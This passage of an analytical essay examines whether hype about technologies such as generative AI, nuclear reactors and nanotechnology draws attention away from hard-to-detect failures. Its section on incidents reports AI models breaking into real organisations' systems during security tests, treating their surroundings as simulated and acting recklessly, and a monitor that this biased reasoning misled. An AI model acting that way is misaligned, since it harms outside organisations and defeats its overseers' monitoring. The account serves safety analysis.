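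Part of the disagreement comes from a change in how Gartner describes its phases. In 2003 Linden and Fenn described the peak as a time of almost no adoption. Gartner now says that product usage increases during the peak, but that there is still more hype than proof. Under the 2003 description, a technology that millions of people use every day would have been an odd candidate for the trough. Today it can be in the trough if many of the companies that bought it have not got the returns they hoped for, regardless of what the models can do.

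The evidence on generative AI for premise 1 is incomplete. Expectations clearly rose, and some companies have since become less enthusiastic, but there has been no withdrawal of money like those in 1973 and 1987. Whether expectations were inflated depends on which ones are meant, because people hold separate expectations about how profitable AI products will be, what AI systems will be able to do, and what harm they will cause.

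### Products

The case that expectations about AI were inflated is strongest for what companies hope to gain from AI products. Gartner (2026) reports that only 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision), while more than 60% expect to do so within two years. It also predicts that companies will cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk controls.

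The gap between 17% and 60% is not yet a failure, since the two years have not passed. The cancellations are also a forecast, and Gartner, which made it, sells advice on avoiding them. Still, Gartner says that buyers' concerns have moved from what models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth their cost, as one would expect if the underlying technology worked but the products disappointed buyers.

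This disappointment may draw more attention to some failures that are hard to detect, contrary to the usual argument about hype. Gartner lists "AI observability" tools, which monitor AI systems in use and detect silent failures and plausible but wrong answers, among the most important developments on its 2026 chart. It describes the market for these tools as immature and fragmented. A company is more likely to find an error like the insurance company's underpayments once it stops asking what a model can do and starts asking whether its answers are right.

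### Capabilities

Recent expectations about AI capabilities have mostly been too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders' forecasts were slightly too optimistic.

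Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they had already reached $100 billion in July.

Customers were spending more on AI than forecasters expected, even though many projects had yet to pay off. The successful uses may have been valuable enough to outweigh the failures, or companies may have been buying in the hope of later returns. Hype would account for part of the revenue only in the second case.

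Todd's scoring also has limits as a test of premise 1. It covers 18 months, so it cannot show whether claims made in 2023 were excessive. It includes only people whose predictions were precise enough to score, and much of what reaches directors and ministers is too vague for that. A forecast that came true could still have been a lucky guess. But if the evidence had favoured slower progress and forecasters had been unlucky, their errors would probably have been less consistent across groups. The surge in expectations about capabilities in this period looks more like a late correction than hype.

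Confusing products with capabilities could lead to bad safety decisions. Suppose the insurance company's directors read that generative AI is in the trough and conclude that the technology has stalled. They cancel their evaluation of the next model just as it becomes able to approve claims on its own. They based their decision on news about other companies' profits, which gave them no reason to think the next model would be less capable.

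### Harms

At least one widely shared warning about AI predicted far more than happened. Before the 2024 elections, many journalists and officials expected a flood of deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, video or audio of things that never happened. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years and cited AI as a reason. Later that month, New Hampshire voters received a call in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice urging them not to vote in the state's primary.

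In December 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an analysis by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They examined every case in a database that WIRED magazine had compiled from elections around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive. For example, a candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content would usually have been cheap to make without AI. They concluded that demand for misinformation matters more than supply, because people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe.

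The count of 78 is a minimum, because a database of known cases misses fakes that circulated in private messages or that nobody recognised. The number of fakes is also a poor measure of their effect, since one convincing recording on the eve of a close election could matter more than a hundred jokes. And even if there are cheap ways to make fakes without AI, AI still matters if it lets one person produce convincing fakes in many languages at once.

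The warnings may also have reduced the harm. In February 2024, within weeks of the New Hampshire call, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing law against unwanted automated calls covered AI-generated voices. Rules like this could have deterred some imitators, though a ruling in one country cannot explain why the flood did not appear in so many other countries.

The forecast was probably inflated even given what people could have known at the time. AI could clone voices and faces, and the New Hampshire call showed that someone would use that ability. But political deception had been easy without AI for years. In 2019, a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi spread widely after someone slowed it down to make her seem drunk. Forecasters had good evidence that AI could make fakes, but much weaker evidence that a shortage of fakes had been limiting deception.

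People can make that mistake even when their expectations about capabilities are accurate or too low, because predicting harm also requires assumptions about who will use the capability, whether easier methods already exist and how the victims will respond. Todd's results therefore do not confirm warnings about AI in general, and the quiet elections of 2024 are no reason to dismiss them. A warning about cloned voices in payment fraud, for instance, needs its own evidence, because a criminal gets money at once by deceiving a single cashier, whereas deceiving a single voter has very little effect on an election.

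## Why some threats draw attention and others do not

Under premise 3, a wave of attention to AI raises spending on visible threats by a larger proportion than spending on other threats. Most explanations of why this might happen come from research on older public problems, such as pollution, poverty and food scares.

### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the American public's sense of crisis follows a regular cycle of alarm and boredom more closely than it follows real conditions. The cycle has five stages:

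1. Pre-problem: the problem exists, and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: dramatic events bring the problem to public notice, and people expect a quick solution.
3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would take a lot of money and would hurt groups that benefit from the way things are.
4. Gradual decline: people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue enters its own second stage.
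5. Post-problem: attention is low, with occasional revivals, but most of the agencies and programmes set up earlier carry on.

Visible threats are more likely to enter Downs's issue-attention cycle, because a problem that never produces a dramatic event can stay indefinitely in the first stage, before the public notices it. Failure modes that are hard to fix tend to lose attention in the third stage, even when they are widely known, because interest fades as people discover how much a solution would demand. Prompt injection is well known and may never have a complete fix, so it is the sort of problem Downs would expect the public to tire of.

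Downs thought that problems which go through the cycle usually hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. The insurance company's underpayments fit this description because they affect only some customers, save the company money, and involve no dramatic events. A lawsuit by a sympathetic customer might draw attention to the underpayments for a few weeks, until the directors learned how much it would cost to recheck every old claim.

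Downs based the cycle on observation, without measuring anything. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. These changes had a clear peak in almost every policy area. For example, two-thirds of the changes to environmental organisations came after 1970. The peaks came at or just after the height of public concern, as we would expect if concern leads governments to act.

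But many of the peaks followed real events. Attention to defence peaked in the 1940s because of the Second World War, and attention to energy peaked in the 1970s partly because of an energy crisis. These cases count against Downs's view that attention has little to do with real conditions.

In the five policy areas that Peters and Hogwood highlight, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, as expected in the fifth stage. But their decades are unequal in length, with the first covering less than seven years and the last more than twelve. When activity is calculated per year, the pattern holds for four of the five areas but reverses for transportation. The study is good evidence that institutions remain after attention fades, but weaker evidence for premise 3, because it does not compare visible problems with hidden ones.

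### Availability cascades

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain how one danger can come to dominate public discussion. They start from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. The more people talk about a danger, the more easily examples come to mind and the more plausible the danger seems, so they talk about it even more. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade.

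Two motives keep it going, and both could affect the insurance company's board. One director watches the cloned-voice video and is alarmed. A second, who knows little about fraud, assumes that the first has good reasons. A third has doubts but keeps quiet so as not to look careless. When they vote, the directors seem to agree, although only one of them has looked at any evidence. Kuran and Sunstein stress that deferring to others, as the second director does, is not irrational, since people who know little about a risk can gain by learning from others.

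Some people start cascades deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein call these people "availability entrepreneurs" and find them in government, the media, companies and charities. Corporate campaigners publicise enormous damages awards to build support for limiting lawsuits, and environmental groups publicise disasters such as Chernobyl to build support for regulation. A campaigner against a hard failure mode often has no such case to publicise.

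The theory predicts that alarm can spread without new evidence. The 2024 warnings about election deepfakes partly fit this prediction, since they went further than the evidence supported. But the officials and journalists who gave them may have reached the same conclusion independently after hearing about the New Hampshire call that used a cloned voice. Showing that a cascade occurred would require tracing which of them relied on other people's warnings.

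Laboratory experiments on how warnings spread have had mixed results. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, people in a network could send their neighbours signals of danger or safety. When a disaster was coming, false reassurance spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds. A group may therefore need some experience of a danger before its members readily pass on warnings about it, which would make warnings about unprecedented dangers less likely to spread.

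Social processes can mute a danger as well as exaggerate it, as *The social amplification of risk framework* explicitly allows. Reassurance that spreads from person to person would be much harder to notice than a scare, because it produces few headlines and no new agencies.

### Who gains from a visible threat

Journalists need something new to report. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), says that a shooting gets heavy coverage, but reporters move on unless there are further events. He adds that consensus is hard to turn into a compelling story. A fault that recurs every day and that no engineer disputes is therefore poor material for news.

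Scientists and officials can gain from publicity too. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) describes the sociologist Ulrike Felt's study of how the press in four countries covered high-temperature superconductors in the late 1980s. The field was short of money, and its scientists could use press coverage to strengthen their position when they competed for funds. Policymakers could use it to justify their priorities.

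American universities knew that they needed public support, and the American press wrote about technological dreams and competition with Japan. Newspapers in Switzerland, Germany and Austria gave more technical detail and speculated much less, even though researchers in Zurich had made an important discovery in the field. The science was the same everywhere, so it can't explain the difference. Felt attributes the difference to pressure on American scientists to win over the public, but the countries' newspapers may simply have had different habits. The study is about a promise, so applying it to threats requires assuming that the same pressures operate.

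Politicians also have a reason to prefer threats with a ready remedy. Downs noted that American leaders are under strong pressure to claim they can solve every problem. Kuran and Sunstein worried about officials giving in to public alarm, and proposed better insulating civil servants from it and creating an accessible database of scientific information about risks.

Commercial incentives favour threats that vendors can sell products against, which are not always the ones already in the news. A company that sells a detector for cloned voices will find more customers after a video with a cloned voice spreads. But vendors can also profit by telling customers about failures they have never heard of, as sellers of AI monitoring tools do.

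### What people can measure

A demonstration or benchmark of a threat gives researchers something to publish and funders something to assess. Suppose one team at the insurance company reports that its detector now catches 90% of cloned voices, up from 80%. Another team looks for underpayments but has no figure to report, because it has no list of correct payments to check against. After a few budget rounds, the first team may well be larger, even if the directors think both problems matter equally.

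The best test would be whether work on a problem grows after someone publishes a benchmark for it, while the danger stays the same. Anthropic's experience with its Claude models is a much smaller case. According to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began testing the models' hacking ability in February 2025 with 40 ready-made challenges and added more benchmarks as they became available.

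Anthropic had also seen models engage in "biased reasoning", selectively interpreting evidence to justify what they are doing. But it acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it did not closely track this behaviour across training runs until the summer of 2026. Ease of measurement may not be the only reason hacking received more attention. Anthropic uses hacking tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so the tests would have been a priority even if they had been harder to build.

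Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. One version was trained on tasks it could not legitimately complete and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this other version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

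Anthropic now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake. Staff could notice the difference in usability every day, but tests could barely detect the difference in alignment. The company also had weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy, so it wasn't simply ignoring a known danger. Nothing in its account suggests that publicity influenced the choice, so a hard failure mode can evidently be neglected even without hype.

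### When Claude models broke into real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. On July 30 it reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises, and it later found a fourth incident. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment online.

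The public heard a story about AI systems hacking companies. ABC News' headline, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), was accurate. Muncaster's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*, went further than Anthropic's account, in which the models used an open path and none deliberately tried to escape. A misconfigured network, which engineers already know how to fix, is a much duller story.

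At first Anthropic also emphasised the network, and in July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its mind, because the models had played down considerable evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

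The word "escaped" was misleading, but the newspapers' focus on the models was closer to the company's later view than the company's first explanation was. A vivid account can draw attention to the right part of a problem even if it gets the mechanism wrong.

The hacking was more visible than the problems that made the failure hard to catch. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its monitoring systems, which reads both a model's written reasoning and its actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did. The reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated, and this bias misled the monitor as it had misled the model. When researchers removed the reasoning and ran the monitor on the actions alone, it flagged about 50%.

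In this case publicity drew effort toward a hard failure mode. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Without the search, the evidence might have remained unnoticed in the files. The company then built tests for biased reasoning and expanded the training meant to reduce it. It also addressed the more visible part of the problem by improving its monitoring and tightening the isolation of its test environments.

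The new tests show that such a failure is much harder to measure than to report. Anthropic ran its models through twelve simulated scenarios, five times each, and found much less biased reasoning in the newest models. But a model that decides during one of these tests that it is in a simulation is correct, so a good score may not predict how it will behave on a real network, as Anthropic acknowledges. Nearly all the details also come from the company itself, although it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigate.

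### When a vivid event is good evidence

How much an event should change people's minds depends on how surprising it would be if the danger were small. Suppose the insurance company's directors think there is a 10% chance that cloned-voice fraud is common, hitting one company in five each year, and a 90% chance that it is rare, hitting one in a hundred. They have been watching one similar company, and this year criminals hit it. The probability that the fraud is common should now be

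(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.69

or about 69%. Now suppose instead that the directors only know from the news that criminals hit at least one of a thousand companies. This was almost certain to happen even if the fraud is rare, because the chance that all thousand would escape is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. The directors should still put the probability at about 10%. The video is equally frightening in both cases, but it is strong evidence only in the first.

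News reports are usually weak evidence of how common a threat is, because reporters choose the most striking event from a very large number. They can still be informative if they show that something people had assumed impossible can happen. Anthropic's four incidents came from a great many test runs, so they are weak evidence of how often models behave this way. But even one was enough to show that the company's audits could miss serious misbehaviour.

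Starting with measurable problems has a similar defence. A team that can measure its results can tell whether its methods work before trying them on harder problems, which supports Christiano's argument about prerequisites. Kuran and Sunstein likewise say that publicity campaigns often do good by starting debate about problems that had gone unmentioned for years. The danger is that people keep working on the measurable problem after further work on it has become less useful than work on a harder one.

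### Visible to whom?

Sunstein argued in *Precautions against What?* (2005) that different groups, and even nations, fear different risks partly because of the availability heuristic. For AI, the clearest evidence about the general public comes from a study designed to find messages that would get people to act.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025 to find what would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote eighteen messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this fifteen times.

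Of the six topics, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. A poll about worries would have missed the gap between jobs and existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, while 57% in their own five-country survey were concerned about its effect on jobs.

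The method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show how many people any message would get to act. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of each one also affects the results. A single unpopular message pulled down the average for mental health. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely saw the issue as political and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

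The result is more credible because the researchers say that warnings of extinction first moved them to act. They want the public to demand regulation that would also reduce catastrophic risks, but they concluded that such warnings were the wrong way to build that demand.

Audétat seems to suggest the opposite, asking why pessimistic stories about technology have been so successful. The essay opens with a schoolboy who had seen the film *WALL-E* and told Audétat in 2017 that machines would soon do everything, leaving him without a job or a place in society. He feared what the AI industry was promising. Similarly, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's optimistic 1923 vision of pregnancy outside the body owes its fame to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which mocked it.

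According to Audétat, the more popular a promise is, the harder it is for investors and officials to ignore, whether its popularity comes from enthusiasm or concern. After the United States launched its nanotechnology initiative in 2001, stories spread about tiny machines and brains connected to computers. These stories made many scientists uneasy, but European decision-makers could think of no response except to fund nanotechnology and stay competitive.

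People tend to judge how likely a threat is by how easily they can recall examples, a habit called the availability heuristic. Fiction may also supply examples of threats that nobody has experienced, and almost everyone has seen an AI takeover in a film. Bad news may spread more easily too. *From Storytelling to Facebook* describes earlier experiments in which negative and threatening content did well as people retold stories to one another. Audétat's account is plausible, but it rests on an interpretation of selected examples and does not compare the stories that spread with gloomy ones that did not.

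The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Audétat explains what people talk about, while the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues measured what they might act on. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the 2023 warning about extinction attracted much attention. Yet online searches for "AI extinction" remained very low, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news stories in August 2025 linked chatbots to suicides. They suggest that people push away thoughts of their own death, and that films make an AI takeover seem like a supervillain's plot, which would make extinction familiar but easy to dismiss.

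The survey is the better guide to what ordinary voters will press for, despite its limits, but voters rarely decide how a foundation divides its grants or which tests a laboratory runs. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public gives an issue low priority. The risk of extinction could therefore attract research money even if it leaves most people unmoved, and job losses could dominate an election without changing what safety researchers work on. The visible threat may be unemployment for a minister facing voters and extinction for a foundation officer who entered the field because of warnings about it, even though work on preventing extinction includes some of the hardest problems to measure.

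## Nuclear reactors, nanotechnology and self-driving cars

Nuclear reactors, nanotechnology and self-driving cars each came with great promises and at least one memorable danger. American reactor experts prepared for a large pipe to break. Writers on nanotechnology imagined tiny machines that would copy themselves until they consumed all living things. Researchers asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should kill if it had to kill someone. The failures that occurred, or that the evidence pointed to, were more ordinary. Whether hype caused people to neglect these failures differs for each technology.

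### The reactor boom

A power reactor splits uranium atoms to heat water. Control rods can stop the splitting within seconds, but the radioactive material already in the core keeps giving off heat, at first about 7% of the amount produced before the shutdown. Without cooling water, that heat is enough to melt the core. Experts therefore feared a loss of cooling water more than any other accident.

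Expectations about nuclear power rose sharply in the mid-1960s, after General Electric and Westinghouse began selling complete plants at fixed prices and at a loss. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that American utilities ordered four plants in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. One former power company president called this the "great bandwagon market". New designs reached 1,000 megawatts, when the industry had run only plants of about 200 megawatts or less. This was hype in the sense used here, because buyers were relying on performance that nobody had yet demonstrated at that size.

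Larger reactors also brought a new danger, because their cores produced more heat after a shutdown but manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In 1966 a panel of outside advisers warned the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that a molten core might burn through the building's concrete floor. Engineers called this scenario the China syndrome, after their joke that the core would keep going to China. If containment could fail, safety depended on emergency cooling systems, which flood the core with water when the normal supply is lost. Regulators judged these systems mainly by whether they could cope with the sudden break of a very large pipe.

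The AEC had little evidence that they could. It had planned a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but it kept moving money from this and other safety projects to the fast breeder, a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it used. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called the breeder a "priority national goal". The AEC's regulatory staff objected. The episode is good evidence that a promised technology can draw money away from safety work. However, the work that lost money was research on large breaks, the danger that worried reactor experts most, so the episode does not show a visible threat displacing a hidden one.

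### The emergency-cooling hearings

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated it electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected more. Steam pressure blocked the new water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the result cast doubt on the calculations engineers used for real plants.

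The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and issued interim rules in June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, but the news leaked. The Union of Concerned Scientists, then a little-known group of critics, predicted that emergency cooling was likely to fail and might cause an unprecedented peacetime catastrophe. The AEC agreed to public hearings, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973. Walker (2004) counts 125 days of sessions and 22,380 pages of transcript in *Three Mile Island*, while Walker and Wellock give 135 days.

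Several government researchers testified that they shared some of the critics' doubts, especially about computer programs that nobody had checked against full-scale experiments. The final rules lowered the temperature limit for the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. AEC staff estimated that some plants would have to cut output by up to 20%, and Westinghouse redesigned its fuel.

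The hearings also raised research spending. Dixy Lee Ray became head of the AEC in 1973. According to *Seventies*, an online history of reactor safety research, she put this research under new management and pushed to greatly expand its funding. Much of the effort went to the delayed Idaho test reactor, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, conceived in 1963 to study large breaks. It ran its first nuclear test, of a large break, in December 1978. A 1979 conference paper, *Overview of the LOFT experimental program*, lists ten proposed tests of a complete break in a main pipe carrying water to the core, and three tests of smaller breaks.

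This sequence fits premises 2 and 3. Controversy raised spending, and much of the new money went to the danger being debated. But the programme was already focused on large breaks ten years before the money arrived, so the controversy may have enlarged it without changing its direction.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped supplying water to the equipment that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. Backup pumps started, but someone had left two of their valves closed. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut itself down. The relief valve then failed to close, and cooling water poured out through it.

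A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. When it went out, the operators assumed that the valve had shut. More than 100 alarms went off, and the operators had no way to tell which ones were important. Emergency cooling came on automatically. But steam forming in the core was pushing water up into a tank, and the operators relied on that tank's gauge. The system therefore seemed too full when it was losing water, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for over two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

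Engineers call this a small-break accident. After a large break, the reactor loses its water so fast that only automatic equipment can respond in time. A small break develops slowly and gives people time to intervene, but that helps only if they understand what is happening. A plant that can survive a large break is therefore not necessarily safe from a small one.

The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. Operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling, but after about 20 minutes one of them found the fault. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so it suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed both plants, wrote in an internal memo that core damage would have been possible, "perhaps probable", at full power. The company never sent the plants' owners the guidance its safety experts had drafted.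 An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC in 1975, had also noticed the danger, as had an engineer at another utility.

President Jimmy Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, known as the Kemeny Commission, concluded that regulators and industry had naturally begun by asking what the worst possible equipment failure was. They studied large breaks diligently and developed a "preoccupation" with them, along with an attitude that anyone who could control a large break need not worry about less important accidents. The commission thought combinations of minor faults deserved thorough study because they were likely to happen much more often.

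The stuck valve was a hard failure mode only because operators found it difficult to detect. Clear instructions and a light showing the valve's true position would have done much to fix the problem, but before 1979 nobody with the power to act had paid attention to it.

### What experts already knew

One member of the commission, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, objected to part of this account. He agreed with most of the commission's conclusions, including that small breaks needed more emphasis, but wrote in *Supplemental Views* that experts had known about, analysed and predicted this kind of accident. He also rejected the suggestion that concentrating on large breaks had left the operators unprepared for the hydrogen gas that formed in the damaged core. He argued that an analysis of a break of any size would have predicted large amounts of hydrogen if it had assumed that operators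 would cut the emergency water as they did.

Pigford was right that the knowledge existed. The AEC had commissioned the Reactor Safety Study in 1972 from a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT. The team traced chains of component failures and multiplied their probabilities to estimate the risk from a whole plant. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) shows that the AEC's leaders hoped the results would reassure the public. They expected the team to confirm that a reactor had about a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown in a year of operation.

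The 1974 draft instead put the chance of a serious accident at one in 17,000. Most of the risk came from seemingly minor events, such as small breaks, human errors and single faults that disabled several systems at once. The final version followed in 1975. The AEC had conceived the study partly as public relations, but it revealed the danger of these neglected events more clearly than years of argument over large breaks had.

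According to the Kemeny Commission, the study showed that small breaks were much more likely than the large ones that plants were designed to withstand, and could have the same consequences. It added that, given the study's figures and more than 400 reactor-years of American experience, an accident like the one at Three Mile Island "should have been expected". This can be true of the leak but hardly of the melted core, because at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a serious accident in 400 reactor-years is only about 2% (400 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 0.024).

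Regulators made little use of the study, partly because it had serious flaws. In September 1978 a review group appointed by the NRC reported that neither the agency's research nor its regulation adequately reflected the importance of small breaks and human error (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary, which critics said the data did not support. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. Pigford's point makes the neglect harder to excuse, because ignorance cannot explain it.

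### Engineering habit or hype?

The Kemeny Commission's explanation rests on the old engineering habit of asking for the worst case, not on hype. The habit is often a good one, because engineers who lack reliable probabilities can at least design for the most severe accident they can think of. The dates support this explanation. A 1957 government study had already estimated that a sudden loss of cooling water, combined with the failure of emergency cooling and containment, would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Planning for the Idaho test reactor began in 1963, before the boom, and technical advisers warned about the China syndrome years before the public hearings.

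A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama gives further support. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a lighted candle set fire to the material sealing the holes around the electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and completely disabled one reactor's emergency cooling. The accident gave critics a clear example of human error, yet the NRC's corrective measures dealt largely with plant design, materials and equipment. Walker points out that the agency knew that the staff were poorly trained and that communications had broken down, but did not treat these as general problems. Publicity can hardly explain the agency's focus on equipment, because human error was the most publicised part of the accident.

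The boom's inflated promises still contributed to the neglect, mainly by overloading regulators. Between 1965 and 1970, their staff grew by about 50% while their licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%. The NRC later put timely licensing among its top priorities and assigned few people to study what went wrong at working plants, which is why the lesson of Davis-Besse was lost. The boom also produced the large reactors that made a molten core so threatening.

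Alarm probably had a smaller effect. It helped to secure funding for the tests of large breaks, and regulators spent time on vivid threats. For example, when opponents appealed against the operating licence for the Three Mile Island reactor in 1978, the issue that got the most attention was whether an airliner might crash into it.

Research on emergency cooling was also useful. The system at Three Mile Island started as designed and would have prevented the damage if the operators had left it running. After the accident, funding shifted to small breaks in the cooling system, which the accident had made a visible threat. Loomis (1985), in *Summary of Semiscale Small Break Loss-of-Coolant Accident Experiments (1979 to 1985)*, covers six years of this work on model reactors. In February 1980, the Idaho test reactor simulated the break of a one-inch pipe, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss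 of Fluid Test Facility* records that it later simulated the Three Mile Island accident.

### Nanotechnology and the fear of self-copying machines

Nanotechnology involves making and using structures between about one and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described future machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He expected them to bring great abundance, but warned that runaway copies might reduce the living world to what became known as "grey goo". Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought this fear to a much wider audience in his April 2000 Wired article, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and called for people to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

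Companies were selling much simpler products, namely sunscreens, coatings and plastics that contained fine particles. A substance that is harmless in lumps can behave differently as a very fine powder, because it has far more surface for its weight and may travel further into the body. In 2008 the toxicologist Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes, tiny hollow fibres, into the abdomens of mice. Long fibres caused inflammation and scarring like those from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. Separate research was needed to find out whether workers or customers would inhale enough fibres to be harmed.

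The two dangers competed for official attention for a while. In 2003 the US Congress requested a study of responsible nanotechnology and listed self-replicating machines first among its topics. British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later denied believing in it. But in a 2004 report requested by the British government, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering judged self-replicating machines too remote to regulate. They recommended that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous until more was known. In the same year Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that nanoscale manufacturing would not need self-replicating machines.

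American spending shows what happened to research on the ordinary danger. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research in the field, reported these amounts in its annual budget documents:

| Fiscal year | Total | Environment, health and safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $1,200 million | $35 million | 2.9% |
| 2006 | $1,351 million | $38 million | 2.8% |
| 2007 | $1,425 million | $48 million | 3.4% |
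| 2008 | $1,554 million | $68 million | 4.4% |
| 2009 | $1,702 million | $75 million | 4.4% |

The figures are less reliable than they appear, because people disagreed about what to count. The initiative's count was meant to include only projects whose main purpose was to study risks. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the 119 projects in the 2006 figure and found that 22 of them, accounting for about 18% of the money, did not meet that standard. Many of the 22 were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards.

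Andrew Maynard, of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in Washington, applied a stricter test and found only about $13 million of highly relevant research that year. Officials had drawn up a wider list of relevant projects worth $68 million. The share for 2006 was therefore about 1% to 5%, depending on the definition.

If the table is roughly right, spending on ordinary risks more than doubled in four years, and its share of the total rose by half. Fear of grey goo does not seem to have displaced this spending. The initiative put little money into Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, and Drexler complained in 2004 that its leaders had excluded it. The fear took up newspaper space and some of the time of politicians and ethicists, the resource Nordmann worried about, but no large research programme was devoted to it.

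Public alarm may even have contributed to the increase. The chemist Vicki Colvin told a congressional committee in 2003 that opinion about nanotechnology could turn from "wow" to "yuck", as it had for genetically modified food, and urged early research on risks. Officials who wanted to protect the field had reason to listen. But toxicologists were publishing worrying results in the same years, and those results alone could explain the increase. The series begins in 2005, so it cannot show whether Joy's article raised or lowered the share.

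In 2006, about 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a household spray called Magic Nano. Investigators later found that the spray contained no nanoparticles, so any money that German funders put into nanoparticle safety because of the first reports would show the effect of alarm alone.

Promises probably explain the small share for risk research better than fears do. Governments created these nanotechnology programmes to develop new materials and industries, and at least 95% of the American money went to research that was not mainly about risk. Risk research was neglected relative to the promised benefits, but judging whether it received too little requires knowing how dangerous the particles were, which the missing research would have shown.

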